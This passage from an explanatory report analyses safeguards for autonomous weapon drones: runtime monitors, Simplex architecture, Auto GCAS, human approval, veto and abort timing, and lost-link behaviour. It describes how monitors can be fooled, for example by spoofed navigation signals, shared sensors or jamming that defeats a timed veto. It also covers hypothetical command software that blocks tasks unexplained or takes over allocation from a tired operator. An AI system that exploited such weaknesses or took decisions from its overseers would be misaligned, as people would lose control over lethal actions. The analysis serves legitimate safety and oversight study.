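Two methods favour the first scenario and one favours the second, although only the formula differs between methods. The numbers come from 1,200 random draws that stand in for a simulation, so they are not evidence about real weapons, but the reversal would be just as possible with real data.

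A commander might also misread the weights. Proportionality gets 0.93 in the second row because the simulated results differed more from the expert's expectations on that measure, not because the expert considered it 13 times as important. Akay and colleagues also argue that a measure that hardly varies should count for less, such as casualties that stay high in every scenario. This is sensible for choosing among the scenarios, since casualties do not separate them, but it is badly wrong as an ethical assessment, because casualties that are high everywhere are a reason to reject all the scenarios. The researchers partly guard against this by having the commander approve the measures beforehand, and they conclude that their results show the need for human judgement.

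Supporters of scoring can reply that buyers would be worse off without scores, because they would have only the supplier's word. Deane-Peter Baker, who leads the UNSW project, told UNSW that international debate about autonomous weapons has stayed at "a level of generality", whereas a benchmark evaluates a specific system. For example, general principles would not have revealed that the search drone marked targets beside civilians, but a count did.

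Both sides seem partly right. Counts of clear violations are useful if testers report them separately and do not let good navigation offset a strike on a clinic. A single readiness score for ethics as a whole would mostly reflect how someone chose to weight its parts.

DARPA set up a group of advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications to help with such choices. According to the DARPA call for bids, they help define the benchmark's conditions, comment on the simulated scenes, advise contractors on breaking down military values, and review how the tested software behaved "from a human vantage point". They are also supposed to contribute views from outside military values. DARPA decides what to do with their input.

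Some of the people best placed to criticise the benchmarks may not want to take part. Peter Asaro, a philosopher and vice chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, said in RealClearBooks' *Inside the Plan to Teach Robots the Laws of War* (2025) that many philosophers are unemployed, and asked how many want to work for the military. Outside critics depend on what DARPA releases. The agency promised in December 2024 that the work would be public, but it had said in its earlier call for bids that it expected to require contractors to get its permission before publishing results.

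## Predicting consequences and enforcing limits while the system runs

A drone that passes every test in simulation can still meet a situation that no tester thought of, so some safeguards have to work during the mission. The drone's software can predict the consequences of each possible action and discard the harmful ones. A simple monitor can also take over when the drone is about to break a fixed limit.

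### Simulating actions before taking them

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, and his colleagues built small robots that simulate their next actions before choosing one. Their software, the consequence engine, contains a model of the robot and of the people and hazards around it. It runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller, which would also work without it. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a loop that repeats twice a second:

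1. A tracking system reports the position and heading of the robot and of anyone nearby.
2. The engine takes one possible action and simulates what would happen to the robot and to the others.
3. An evaluator scores the danger to each of them, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal.
4. The engine repeats steps 2 and 3 for every other possible action.
5. A set of safety and ethical rules ranks the actions, and the controller carries out the best one.

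Under the main ethical rule, if all the actions leave the human equally safe, the robot picks one that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the one least dangerous for the human. In the researchers' example, a robot and a human are both heading for a hole in the ground.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |
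| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | Robot bumps into the human |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Human falls into the hole |

The robot turns right, risking a low-speed collision, because no other move would keep the human out of the hole. Under a rule that banned collisions, it would have let the human fall in.

The team tested this with wheeled robots in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres that contained a virtual hole. One robot had the consequence engine, and a second, standing in for the human, could avoid obstacles but not sense the hole. On its own, the first robot avoided the hole in every run. When the second robot was present, the first cut across its path every time, and the near-collision made the second robot turn away from the hole.

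The number of actions the engine could compare depended on computing speed. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so in each half-second it could simulate 300 seconds of events, or 30 actions for 10 seconds each. Simulating 20 seconds per action would have cut that to 15 actions. The engine predicted only one future for each action. To rank actions by expected harm, it would have to simulate several futures for each one and average the harm, weighted by probability. With ten 10-second futures per action, it could compare only three actions. The robot also depended on an external laptop and tracking cameras, which a drone over a farmhouse would not have.

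### The robot with two others to rescue

The researchers added a second "human", which started at the same distance from the hole as the first. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both of them 3 times and neither of them 14 times, although it always had time to rescue at least one. Winfield (2014), in *On internal models, part 2*, found from the videos that the robot sometimes dithered, starting towards one "human" and then turning towards the other until it was too late to rescue either. The controller kept no record of its previous choice, so each new calculation could reverse the last one. Successful rescues depended a good deal on chance, because small differences in position and timing made one "human" the more urgent case.

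Winfield deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, partly because he thought ethicists should write it. A coin toss would probably have saved somebody in most of the 14 failed runs if the robot had then stuck to the result. A common engineering remedy is hysteresis, where the software changes its choice only if the new option is better by a set margin. But the robot may then continue a rescue after the person has turned away from the hole.

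Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, moved the idea to two humanoid robots, one of which again stood in for a human. There were two destinations, and the researchers could mark either as dangerous. The software inferred where the "human" was going from the direction of its gaze and assumed that it would walk there in a straight line. It then compared up to five places the robot could go: the two destinations and three points along the human's path. It scored each predicted outcome for the robot and the human with

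q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))),

where d is the final distance from the danger in metres. Someone who ends up 0.5 metres away scores 0.92, and someone 0.1 metres away scores 0.18. The software ignored the robot's own score if the human was in danger or had given an order. It changed the robot's destination only if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2.

Without orders, the robot avoided the dangerous destination, but it went there when ordered to. When the human walked towards danger, the robot blocked the way. When the human ordered it elsewhere and then walked towards danger, it blocked the human first and carried out the order afterwards. The priorities worked as the researchers intended, but the tests involved only a handful of trials and a very predictable "human".

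This method is weakest at predicting human behaviour. Vanderelst and Winfield call a general model of human behaviour "a daunting challenge" and hope that narrower models, such as those of factory workers or road users, will be enough. Villagers under attack are much harder to predict than either group. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a 2020 review, notes a related problem. If the world changes while the robot is pursuing a new goal, the engine may create another goal that competes with it.

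The scoring also needs scrutiny. Dennis and Fisher explain that such engines add weighted scores for people's safety, the robot's safety and progress towards its goal. A large enough weight on the goal could therefore outweigh some danger to a person. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how researchers replaced the numbers with logical rules that compare how severe each outcome is and who would suffer it, so that they could formally verify the wheeled robot's choices.

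### Runtime assurance

It is much easier to predict whether a drone can stop than to predict what a frightened person will do. Runtime assurance relies on the easier prediction. A trusted monitor watches a less trusted controller and takes control from it when a safety limit is about to be crossed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the usual parts:

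- The main controller flies the mission. It can be a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
- The backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre, such as braking or levelling the wings and climbing.
- The monitor predicts whether the backup could still keep the system within its limits.
- The switch passes on the main controller's command or replaces it with the backup's.

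Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture. They have to verify only the last three parts, and they don't have to do it again when they update the main controller. This would help a force that changes its drone software every few days, but only for the limits that the monitor enforces. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with runtime assurance.

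The monitor cannot just check whether the system is within its limits now. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit the wall, but no brake can prevent it from doing so. The condition therefore needs three sets of states, where a state includes both position and speed:

- A contains the allowed states, in which the system is breaking no limit.
- B is a smaller set inside A, in which the backup can hold the system safely, such as hovering inside the assigned area.
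- S contains the states from which the backup can still reach B without leaving A.

If φ(t, x) is the state t seconds after the backup takes over in state x, and T is the time allowed for recovery, then

S = {x : φ(t, x) ∈ A for all t from 0 to T, and φ(T, x) ∈ B}.

Before each command u, the monitor predicts the next state F(x, u). If that state is in S, the switch passes the command on; otherwise, the backup takes over. A system that starts in S stays in S, however bad the main controller's commands are, because the backup can bring it to safety from any state in S. This guarantee depends on how accurately the monitor predicts the system's motion.

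### Stopping at a boundary

Suppose the squad's drone must stay inside its assigned square kilometre and is flying straight at the boundary. Its speed is v = 20 metres per second, and it can brake at a = 5 metres per second squared. Up to τ = 0.4 seconds pass before braking starts, including the gap between the monitor's checks. The drone's position estimate may be wrong by e = 5 metres. The drone can still recover if its distance d from the boundary satisfies

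d ≥ vτ + v²/(2a) + e = 8 + 40 + 5 = 53 metres.

The monitor must switch to the backup before the distance falls below 53 metres. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so faster drones need much more room.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Braking distance | Position error | Switch at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 4 m | 10 m | 5 m | 19 m |
| 20 m/s | 8 m | 40 m | 5 m | 53 m |
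| 30 m/s | 12 m | 90 m | 5 m | 107 m |

If the designers forgot the delay and the position error, the monitor would switch 40 metres from the boundary. The drone would travel 8 metres before it began to brake, cross the boundary at about 9 metres per second and stop 8 metres beyond it. A tailwind that reduced the deceleration to 4 metres per second squared would raise the switching distance from 53 to 63 metres, so designers have to assume bad conditions.

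The right backup also depends on the drone and its condition. A winged drone cannot hover, so its backup might be to circle inside the area. Hovering is safe only until the battery runs low. The drone then has to land or fly back, and one carrying an explosive charge cannot safely land just anywhere.

Time limits work in a similar way. If the drone must be out of the area by 10:30 and needs 150 seconds to fly out, the monitor must turn it round by 10:27:30. A separate lock can prevent it from attacking after its authority expires. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a framework that applies such checks to whole missions. It checks whether a command would still let a vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. Checks like these could help a weapon meet Directive 3000.09's requirement on the area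 and duration of its engagements.

However, limits can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft might cross a geofence, the electronic boundary of its permitted airspace, to avoid hitting the ground. Similarly, the squad's drone might enter the protected zone around a clinic to avoid a power line. Someone has to decide beforehand whether that is acceptable.

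### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best operational evidence for runtime assurance comes from fighter aircraft with human pilots. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out over Arizona while turning his F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, saving him less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

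The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted recovery path with a stored terrain map and takes over at the last moment. The US Air Force began fitting it to F-16s in 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports on its page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since then. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots on its page *Auto GCAS*. Neither page is dated, and the counts may differ because the pages were written at different times.

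For comparison, DefenceTalk reports that 34 Air Force F-16s flew into the ground between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people. A count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, so these figures cannot show how much the accident rate has fallen. They do show that a monitor can work for years in ordinary service and can rescue a pilot who can no longer act. AFRL claims that Auto GCAS could prevent 98 per cent of these fatal crashes, but that figure is an estimate rather than a record of crashes prevented.

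### The AI-flown X-62A

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses to test AI pilots. In a DARPA programme, it flew practice dogfights against a human-flown F-16, at times passing within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but never had to during the dogfights. An official quoted by AFRL credits the aircraft's "safety trip system" with letting the team update an AI agent and fly it again within hours.

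This is good evidence that such protection speeds up testing, but it is less evidence of the AI pilots' reliability. By the formula for clean test records, 21 flights without an intervention are consistent with a failure rate of up to 13 per cent per flight, and the software kept changing between flights. The military declined to say how often the AI had won, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft's tests left out real-world sensors, contested environments and uncooperative adversaries, all of which a drone at the tactical edge would have to deal with.

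In September 2024 the same aircraft tested a gentler kind of monitor called Guardrails. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how it blends two commands instead of switching between them:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

The value of λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the set S. The backup was a level 180-degree turn. In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on altitude, area and g-force, the load that a hard manoeuvre puts on the pilot. In one scenario, he pushed towards a geofence for about 25 seconds while Guardrails kept the aircraft flying parallel to it.

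The aircraft stayed within its altitude and area limits, but it exceeded the g-force limits by fractions of a g because the real controls behaved in more complex ways than the model. It also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the altitude floor. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the pilot less control near the limit. The pilot was human, so the flights do not show how the system would handle an AI pilot's commands, though this kind of monitor does not require information about who is flying. (Singletary also runs a company that sells such safety software.) The team had earlier used the method to stop a small four-rotor drone flying at over 100 kilometres per hour before it crossed a geofence, which is closer to the squad's case.

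### Ground vehicles and uncrewed aircraft in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have applied the Simplex architecture to ground robots, where the backup often only needs to slow the robot or stop it. In *Real-time Terrain Analysis for Off-road Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the software adjusts the vehicle's speed to the terrain. When measured roughness passes a threshold, the backup takes over and holds the speed at 1 metre per second. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) compared several controllers for a wheeled robot in 480 simulated runs. A controller trained by trial and error broke the safety requirement when it drove alone but stayed safe with a monitor and a backup.

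The monitor's settings can be wrong too. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) tested a driving monitor, including with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. With one setting, the vehicle sometimes broke its safety limits, and only a more conservative setting kept it safe in every configuration. Even with a formal guarantee, engineers may therefore still have to find a safety margin by testing.

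Developers of uncrewed fighters are starting to separate flight software from mission software, which suits this approach. In February 2026 General Atomics flew its YFQ-42A for more than four hours with mission software from another company, Collins. Separate flight software handles automatic take-offs and landings, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*. If the two are separate, engineers can update the mission software without changing the flight software, but they would still need a monitor to enforce limits on area or time.

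### Why "do not attack a civilian" is harder to monitor

Runtime assurance needs a measure of how close the system is to breaking a limit, and a way to predict how that measure will change. For altitude, separation, area and time, sensors and clocks provide the measurements, and the system can use physics to predict changes. But sensors provide no such measure of whether the man beside the personnel carrier is a civilian, and his status can change suddenly. A soldier who drops his rifle and raises his hands becomes protected at once, without any gradual approach to a limit that a monitor could detect in advance.

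The backup for protecting civilians is simple, because the drone can hold its fire at any time before it commits to an attack. Once it has dropped a bomb that nobody can steer or disarm, no backup remains. Monitoring for civilians is harder. A geofence is easy to monitor, but a fast drone may have trouble stopping before it crosses the boundary.

Engineers can replace the legal rule with a measurable one, such as "break off if the camera detects any person within a set distance of the target". The software then does not have to tell soldiers from civilians. But it would also break off an attack on the carrier whenever the crew stood next to it, and a commander might not accept that.

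The recovery condition applies to this rule as well. Suppose the drone dives at 30 metres per second and needs 60 metres to pull out, so it can break off no later than two seconds before impact. Someone running at 5 metres per second can cover 10 metres in that time. If the explosion is dangerous within 15 metres, the monitor must check for people within 25 metres, though it would still not detect the family inside the farmhouse.

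### Unnecessary interventions

Operators will soon turn off a monitor that intervenes too often. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up by Auto GCAS would probably lead pilots to turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. For example, the system stays inactive during landings and aerial refuelling.

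In a 1995 study to decide what counted as interference, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds before recovery becomes impossible. If Auto GCAS acts later than that, its action does not count as interference, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins for low flying, which gives them less protection.

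False alarms can make a drone useless. A monitor that checks for people ten times a second makes 18,000 checks in a half-hour flight. If it raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 checks, it will interrupt the mission almost twice per flight on average. Engineers could require three alarms in a row, which would remove most isolated errors but not a false alarm caused by a scarecrow, because the scarecrow would still be there in the next image. Waiting for two more checks also adds 0.2 seconds to the delay, in which time a drone flying at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres.

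### Monitors that share the main system's sensors

A monitor also fails if its information is wrong. Suppose an enemy feeds the drone false satellite-navigation signals that make it appear 200 metres inside its area when it is at the boundary. The main controller keeps going and the monitor calculates that the drone has plenty of room to stop, so the drone leaves its area even though both are working as designed.

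Sharing a sensor between the main controller and its monitor can make the system much less reliable. If the controller makes a dangerous error in 1 of 100 missions and the monitor independently misses 1 in 100 such errors, a dangerous error gets through in 1 of 10,000 missions. But if half of the controller's errors come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the monitor, the rate is 0.01 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01), or about 1 in 200 missions, which is about 50 times as often.

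*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) argues that a safety case, the documented argument that a system is safe, must examine everything the two parts share, including sensors, power, processors and timing. Test results can also depend on unusually good equipment. For example, the off-road vehicle in *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) had a navigation unit that located it to within about 4 centimetres. If jamming increased the squad's position error from 5 to 50 metres, its drone would have to start braking 98 metres from the boundary instead of 53.

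Monitors can check their inputs for missing signals or readings outside a reasonable range, and a second, different sensor can expose errors that look plausible. Auto GCAS does not activate if a system it relies on has failed, because a faulty attitude reading might lead it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. An F-16 pilot still has control when Auto GCAS stays inactive, but a drone that has lost its radio link has nobody to take over. Its designers therefore need a fallback that works without the failed sensor, such as disarming the explosive charge and landing.

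## How human authorisation, veto and abort are built in

An onboard monitor can keep the squad's drone inside its area, but a person has to decide whether striking the carrier beside the farmhouse is worth the risk to the family inside. The drone's designers have to give that person a way to make that decision and reverse it. Before that, a commander has to settle which decisions the software may make alone.

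### Delegating authority in Allied IMPACT

The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia built a research system called Allied IMPACT (AIM) so that one person could direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. At the Autonomous Warrior exercise in 2018, a single operator managed 17 vehicles, which would usually take about 68 people, or four per vehicle. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, used AIM as the model for a future tactical command system. They examined it with *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a set of questions about responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability that Australia's defence department released in 2021.

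AIM's operator gives orders by calling a "play", a pre-planned task such as "search an area" or "inspect a point". If the squad's operator called "inspect a point" and marked the farmhouse, the software would suggest a vehicle and a plan, and the operator would approve or change them.

How much the software may do alone depends on the task. Commanders approve some functions in advance, such as monitoring the progress of plans, and the software then performs them without further approval. The software recommends which vehicle to send and by what route, but the operator decides. The COMPACT module compares each plan with stored policies, which in the 2018 trial dealt mainly with airspace and keeping routes apart. For weapons, the Authority Pathway module takes the operator through nine steps based on the law of war, and a commander must give approval at the step "target engagement authorised".

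AIM was not meant for deployment, so some faults were to be expected, but those in its weapons module show how an approval can go wrong even when a person gives it. In the trial, the Authority Pathway failed to update during an engagement. Another module gave details of an engagement that the Authority Pathway did not appear to have approved. When several engagements were in progress, operators sometimes could not tell which one the module was referring to. An operator could then follow all nine steps correctly and still approve a strike on the wrong vehicle.

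The wider ethical risks that Gaetjens and colleagues describe are hypothetical and come from one full-time post over about three months. In one scenario, an operator wants to send a surveillance drone on a shortcut through civilian airspace. Air traffic control agrees, but COMPACT blocks the route without showing why, and the drone arrives after the mission has ended. In another, the software classes a tired operator as overloaded and starts allocating vehicles itself. It may not reassign vehicles the operator already sent on minor tasks, so its allocations get steadily worse. By the time the operator notices, correcting them would disrupt several missions.

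It is unclear who is to blame in such cases. The researchers warn that operators could become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for actions they had little power to control. They recommend that the defence department decide in advance who is accountable for which decisions. One way would be to rank types of decision by risk and require human authorisation above a certain level.

They also ask whether several low-risk decisions can add up to a high-risk one. If so, the software might have to stop and ask for human approval after a certain number of them. For example, the squad's drone might choose its approach route, height and camera angle without asking, and together these choices could give the operator a clear view of the carrier but none of the house.

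### What happens if the human does nothing

The ways of controlling an attack differ most when the person in charge is silent, whether from distraction, injury or a dead radio.

| Control | What the human does | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each engagement | Authorises one particular attack | The drone does not attack |
| Timed veto | Cancels an announced attack before a countdown ends | The drone attacks |
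| Abort after launch | Calls off an attack that is under way | The attack continues |
| Deactivation of the whole system | Switches the system off | The system keeps running |
| Limits fixed before launch | Sets the area, time and permitted targets | The drone may attack anything within the limits already set |

Requiring human approval protects the family in the farmhouse because the system doesn't attack if nobody responds. It is much less protective of a ship under missile attack, where the danger comes from not firing.

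With a timed veto, by contrast, the drone strikes unless the operator stops it in time. Arkin and colleagues cite a similar arrangement called "command by negation", in which a human overseer monitors the weapon's targeting and can override it. The operator has less time to decide than the full countdown. If the drone announces a strike in 15 seconds, the notice takes 3 seconds to arrive, and a veto takes 3 seconds to get back and take effect, the operator has 9 seconds to think. If jamming delays the notice by another 9 seconds, the operator has no time to think, but the drone still strikes because it has received no veto.

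Designers can prevent this by starting the countdown only after the operator's console confirms receipt of the notice and the operator acknowledges it, so that a dead link prevents the attack. AIM had no way for operators to acknowledge a message, so no one could have told from its logs whether an operator had seen a warning and let the attack proceed or had never seen it.

An operator can use an abort to carry out the legal duty to cancel an attack, but only if the weapon can still turn away or disarm itself. Deactivation is cruder because cutting all power to a drone in the air makes it fall, possibly onto a farmhouse. Designers would do better to let the operator disable the weapon separately and keep the navigation running.

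Switching off a system that controls many vehicles is harder still. In one of the Australian scenarios, a cyberattack disables the command software while a single operator is managing 30 vehicles, a job that would usually need about 120 people. A commander who deliberately deactivated the software would leave the operator with the same workload.

Limits set before launch still apply when nobody is monitoring the system, but they cover only the situations the commander foresaw. If nobody enters any limits, the safest design prevents launch.

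### The time an override takes

A button marked "abort" is useful only if the command takes effect in time. Suppose that the operator has approved a strike on the carrier, and the drone is diving towards it when a boy runs into the yard. Stopping the strike takes six steps:

1. **Detection.** The drone's camera records the boy, and the software or the operator notices him.
2. **Alert.** A warning appears on the operator's screen.
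3. **Decision.** The operator understands the warning and presses the button.
4. **Transmission.** The command travels to the drone.
5. **Authentication.** The drone checks that the command came from its own operator, since an enemy who could forge aborts could stop every strike.
6. **Physical effect.** The drone pulls out of its dive.

If T is the time from the boy's appearance to the harm, the override works only if

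t(detection) + t(alert) + t(decision) + t(transmission) + t(authentication) + t(effect) < T.

In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, an opinion essay from the US National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) apply the same principle to alerts. They say designers should time alerts "to enable response before consequence" but give no figures, so the table below uses assumed ones for the drone and for a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. For the gun, the harm to prevent is firing at a friendly aircraft that the radar has misidentified as a missile.

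| Step | Diving drone | Ship's gun |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Alert | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Decision | 6.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Transmission | 1.0 s | 0.1 s |
| Authentication | 0.5 s | 0.1 s |
| Physical effect | 2.0 s | 0.3 s |
| **Total** | **12.0 s** | **8.0 s** |
| Time before harm | 30.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Margin | 18.0 s | −3.0 s |

The drone is 900 metres from the carrier and flying at 30 metres per second, so the operator has 30 seconds and needs 12 to abort. If the boy appears in the last 12 seconds of the dive, when the drone is less than 360 metres away, the abort will come too late and the human is effectively out of the loop. An onboard monitor that pulled the drone out as soon as it detected a person would need only 4 seconds, or 120 metres, but it would also abort when it detected the carrier's own crew.

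Delays quickly use up these margins. If jamming delays the command by 10 seconds, the total rises to 22 seconds and the last safe distance to 660 metres. Delays also build up when one operator controls several drones. If four drones raise alerts at once and each decision takes 6 seconds, the operator reaches the fourth alert 18 seconds late. The total for that drone is 30 seconds, which is already too long. A force that saves 67 people by giving one operator 17 vehicles therefore has to estimate how many of those vehicles are likely to need a decision at the same time.

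The gun has a much shorter deadline. Its radar detects an object 5 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres per second, and the gun has to open fire when the object is 1.5 kilometres away. The object covers those 3,500 metres in 5 seconds. Everything except the decision takes 2 seconds, which leaves the operator 3 seconds. That may be enough to press a button but is hardly enough to identify the object. If the gun had to wait for approval instead, the same 8 seconds would pass and the missile would hit the ship.

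Against an object travelling at 250 metres per second, roughly the speed of an airliner, the same gun allows 14 seconds, 6 more than the operator needs. A designer could therefore let the gun fire by itself at very fast objects and require approval for slower ones. An enemy might then use slow missiles to gain a few seconds, but the operator would still have time to approve the shot.

### Arkin's two-way override

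Most overrides only let a person stop a machine. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, also wanted a person to be able to make the machine fire. He told Hyman that the negative override is "like a big red button" that says "don't shoot". The positive override lets the operator make the robot engage a target it has refused to engage.

In Arkin's design, the responsibility advisor handles human authorisation and records who has accepted responsibility for what. Before the mission, the operator confirms the date of their training and that they understand the prohibitions in force, including any that have changed since. The advisor then displays every obligation that could lead the robot to use lethal force, with an explanation and a justification, and the operator must tick off each one. Each rule carries a short and a detailed description in words for this purpose (Arkin, Ulam and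 Duncan, 2009, *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*). The operator also reads expert ethicists' opinions of similar past missions, and a final authorisation completes the process.

During the mission, the advisor has to explain the robot's refusals. If the operator overrides a refusal, the advisor warns of the consequences and requires the operator to accept responsibility. Arkin and colleagues argue that the robot itself should never set aside the law of war. They might allow a human to do so, but only in what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls an "imminent catastrophe", and that person must bear the guilt.

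A mistaken negative override wastes an opportunity and may leave friendly troops exposed, while a mistaken positive override can kill the people the governor was protecting. A positive override can be legitimate when it corrects a factual error, such as when the governor refuses to strike because its map still shows a clinic that closed a year ago. Using one to hit a working clinic because the mission is urgent is illegal, even if the operator accepts responsibility. The software might not be able to distinguish the two requests. A safer design would require the operator to state which fact is wrong and a second person to check it, which would add to the decision time.

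Arkin's group presented the advisor as an answer to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that it would be unjust to hold a commander responsible for a fully autonomous robot's war crimes. The group replied that responsibility is explicit if the operator has read and accepted every obligation. This answer is fair when the robot does what the obligations describe, but much weaker when the recognition software mistakes a tractor for a carrier, because the operator accepted a rule about carriers and had no say in the mistake. The operator's acceptance could then create the moral crumple zone that worries the Australian researchers.

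### Codified keys

Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, criticised Arkin's governor as a bottleneck that can only block attacks and does not learn. He proposed a "codified key", a record that a weapon creates each time it senses a target. The key lists the time, what the sensors detected, whether the target seems hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined, and how much fuel and ammunition the weapon has left. Its contents trigger one of 14 switching rules.

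Some rules start an attack, including one for a target that the weapon has learned to regard as hostile by watching it. Others forbid an attack, leave it to a human operator, or stop it when the target surrenders or a ceasefire begins. Under the "mistaken-abort" rule, a missile turns away when it finds that what it took for a man planting a roadside bomb is a toddler playing marbles. An "impossible-abort" rule prevents an attack when the key contains errors. The "by-pass" rule notes a new key without disturbing the previous one, and the "override" rule cancels a previous action that the weapon has not completed.

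If a key triggers more than one rule, the weapon registers a "key clash", cancels whatever it has not yet carried out and waits for a new key. This precaution can fail because one rule disarms a weapon that can no longer move and another destroys it. A stranded ground robot would trigger both, cancel both and remain armed in the road. Ranking the rules, with abort and disarm at the top, would solve this.

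This is one author's proposal, with no code and no reported test. Its rules also require the missile to recognise the toddler before it can abort, and that recognition is the hardest part of the problem.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense sets three requirements for the interface between an operator and an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by clearly showing which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. If a weapon needs senior officials' approval, they check these points again before it is fielded.

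AIM's weapons module would have had trouble with at least the first two, since operators could not always tell which engagement it referred to. But the directive sets no time limits, so a screen could show everything clearly and still leave the operator only three seconds to act. The closest it comes to a deadline is in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which must be designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even after a system failure. The ship's gun would meet this definition only if one burst at the wrong aircraft counted as acceptable damage, or if something slowed the gun down.

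Under the directive's clause on ending engagements, a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its intended limits must stop if its link is down, because it cannot get further input from an operator. The clause does not require a drone to stop if it loses its link while still within those limits.

The 2012 edition required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon would not select and engage targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 edition has no such clause, but its definitions have a similar effect. A drone that picks new targets after losing its link counts as autonomous and normally needs senior review, though the reviewers can approve it.

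### When the link drops

Lost-link behaviour is what a system is set to do when it loses contact with its operator. The commander in effect orders this behaviour before launch, without knowing the situation in which the system will carry it out. Each of the usual choices has its own risk.

| Behaviour | Risk to civilians | Risk to the squad |
|---|---|---|
| Abort the attack | An aborted missile may come down in the wrong place | The enemy can stop attacks by jamming |
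| Return | An armed drone may fly home over houses | Its path may lead the enemy to the squad |
| Loiter | The drone may run out of power and crash | The enemy has longer to shoot it down |
| Continue | The strike goes ahead even if people have arrived | Friendly troops near the target cannot call it off |

AIM's vehicles could continue their mission without contact and then return to a set position. This is usually harmless for a drone that carries only a camera, but a drone with an explosive charge may kill someone by completing its mission. The United States also developed a component that let the vehicles coordinate to reach their goals after losing contact with AIM, though the final system left it out. In a group of armed drones, such a component might reassign a strike from the drone whose camera view the operator had approved to one that views the yard from another side.

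Before the drone can follow any of these instructions, it has to determine that the link is really lost. The squad's video freezes every few seconds. If the drone treated one second of silence as a lost link, it would abort almost every attack. If it waited 10 seconds during its dive, it would travel another 300 metres.

The right behaviour also depends on the stage of the mission. While the drone is still searching under orders that require approval, it can loiter and then return. With 12 minutes of battery left, 100 seconds of flying time to the squad and 2 minutes in reserve, it could wait for up to 8 minutes and 20 seconds. If the link came back after 8 minutes, the operator would need to look at the farmhouse again, because any earlier approval would be based on an old view of the scene.

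If the link is lost after approval, it is harder to decide whether the drone should abort or continue. Aborting protects anyone who has just arrived, but an enemy who knows the drone will abort will put a jammer on every carrier. Continuing defeats the jammer but removes the operator's last chance to call off the strike. A compromise is to continue only if the drone's camera image still matches the approved target and shows nobody nearby, but this leaves the decision to an onboard monitor that raises false alarms. In the worked example, losing the link in the last 3.5 seconds of the dive makes no difference, because sending and authenticating an abort command and pulling out of the dive would take that long anyway.

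### Whether override at machine speed is real control

An operator who has only three seconds to identify an object has very little control, even with a button to press. *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, by Boardman and McNeish of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, discusses this as "nominal human control". The person in such a system has too little time, understanding or power to change what it does, and may be there mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame. The paper is not government policy.

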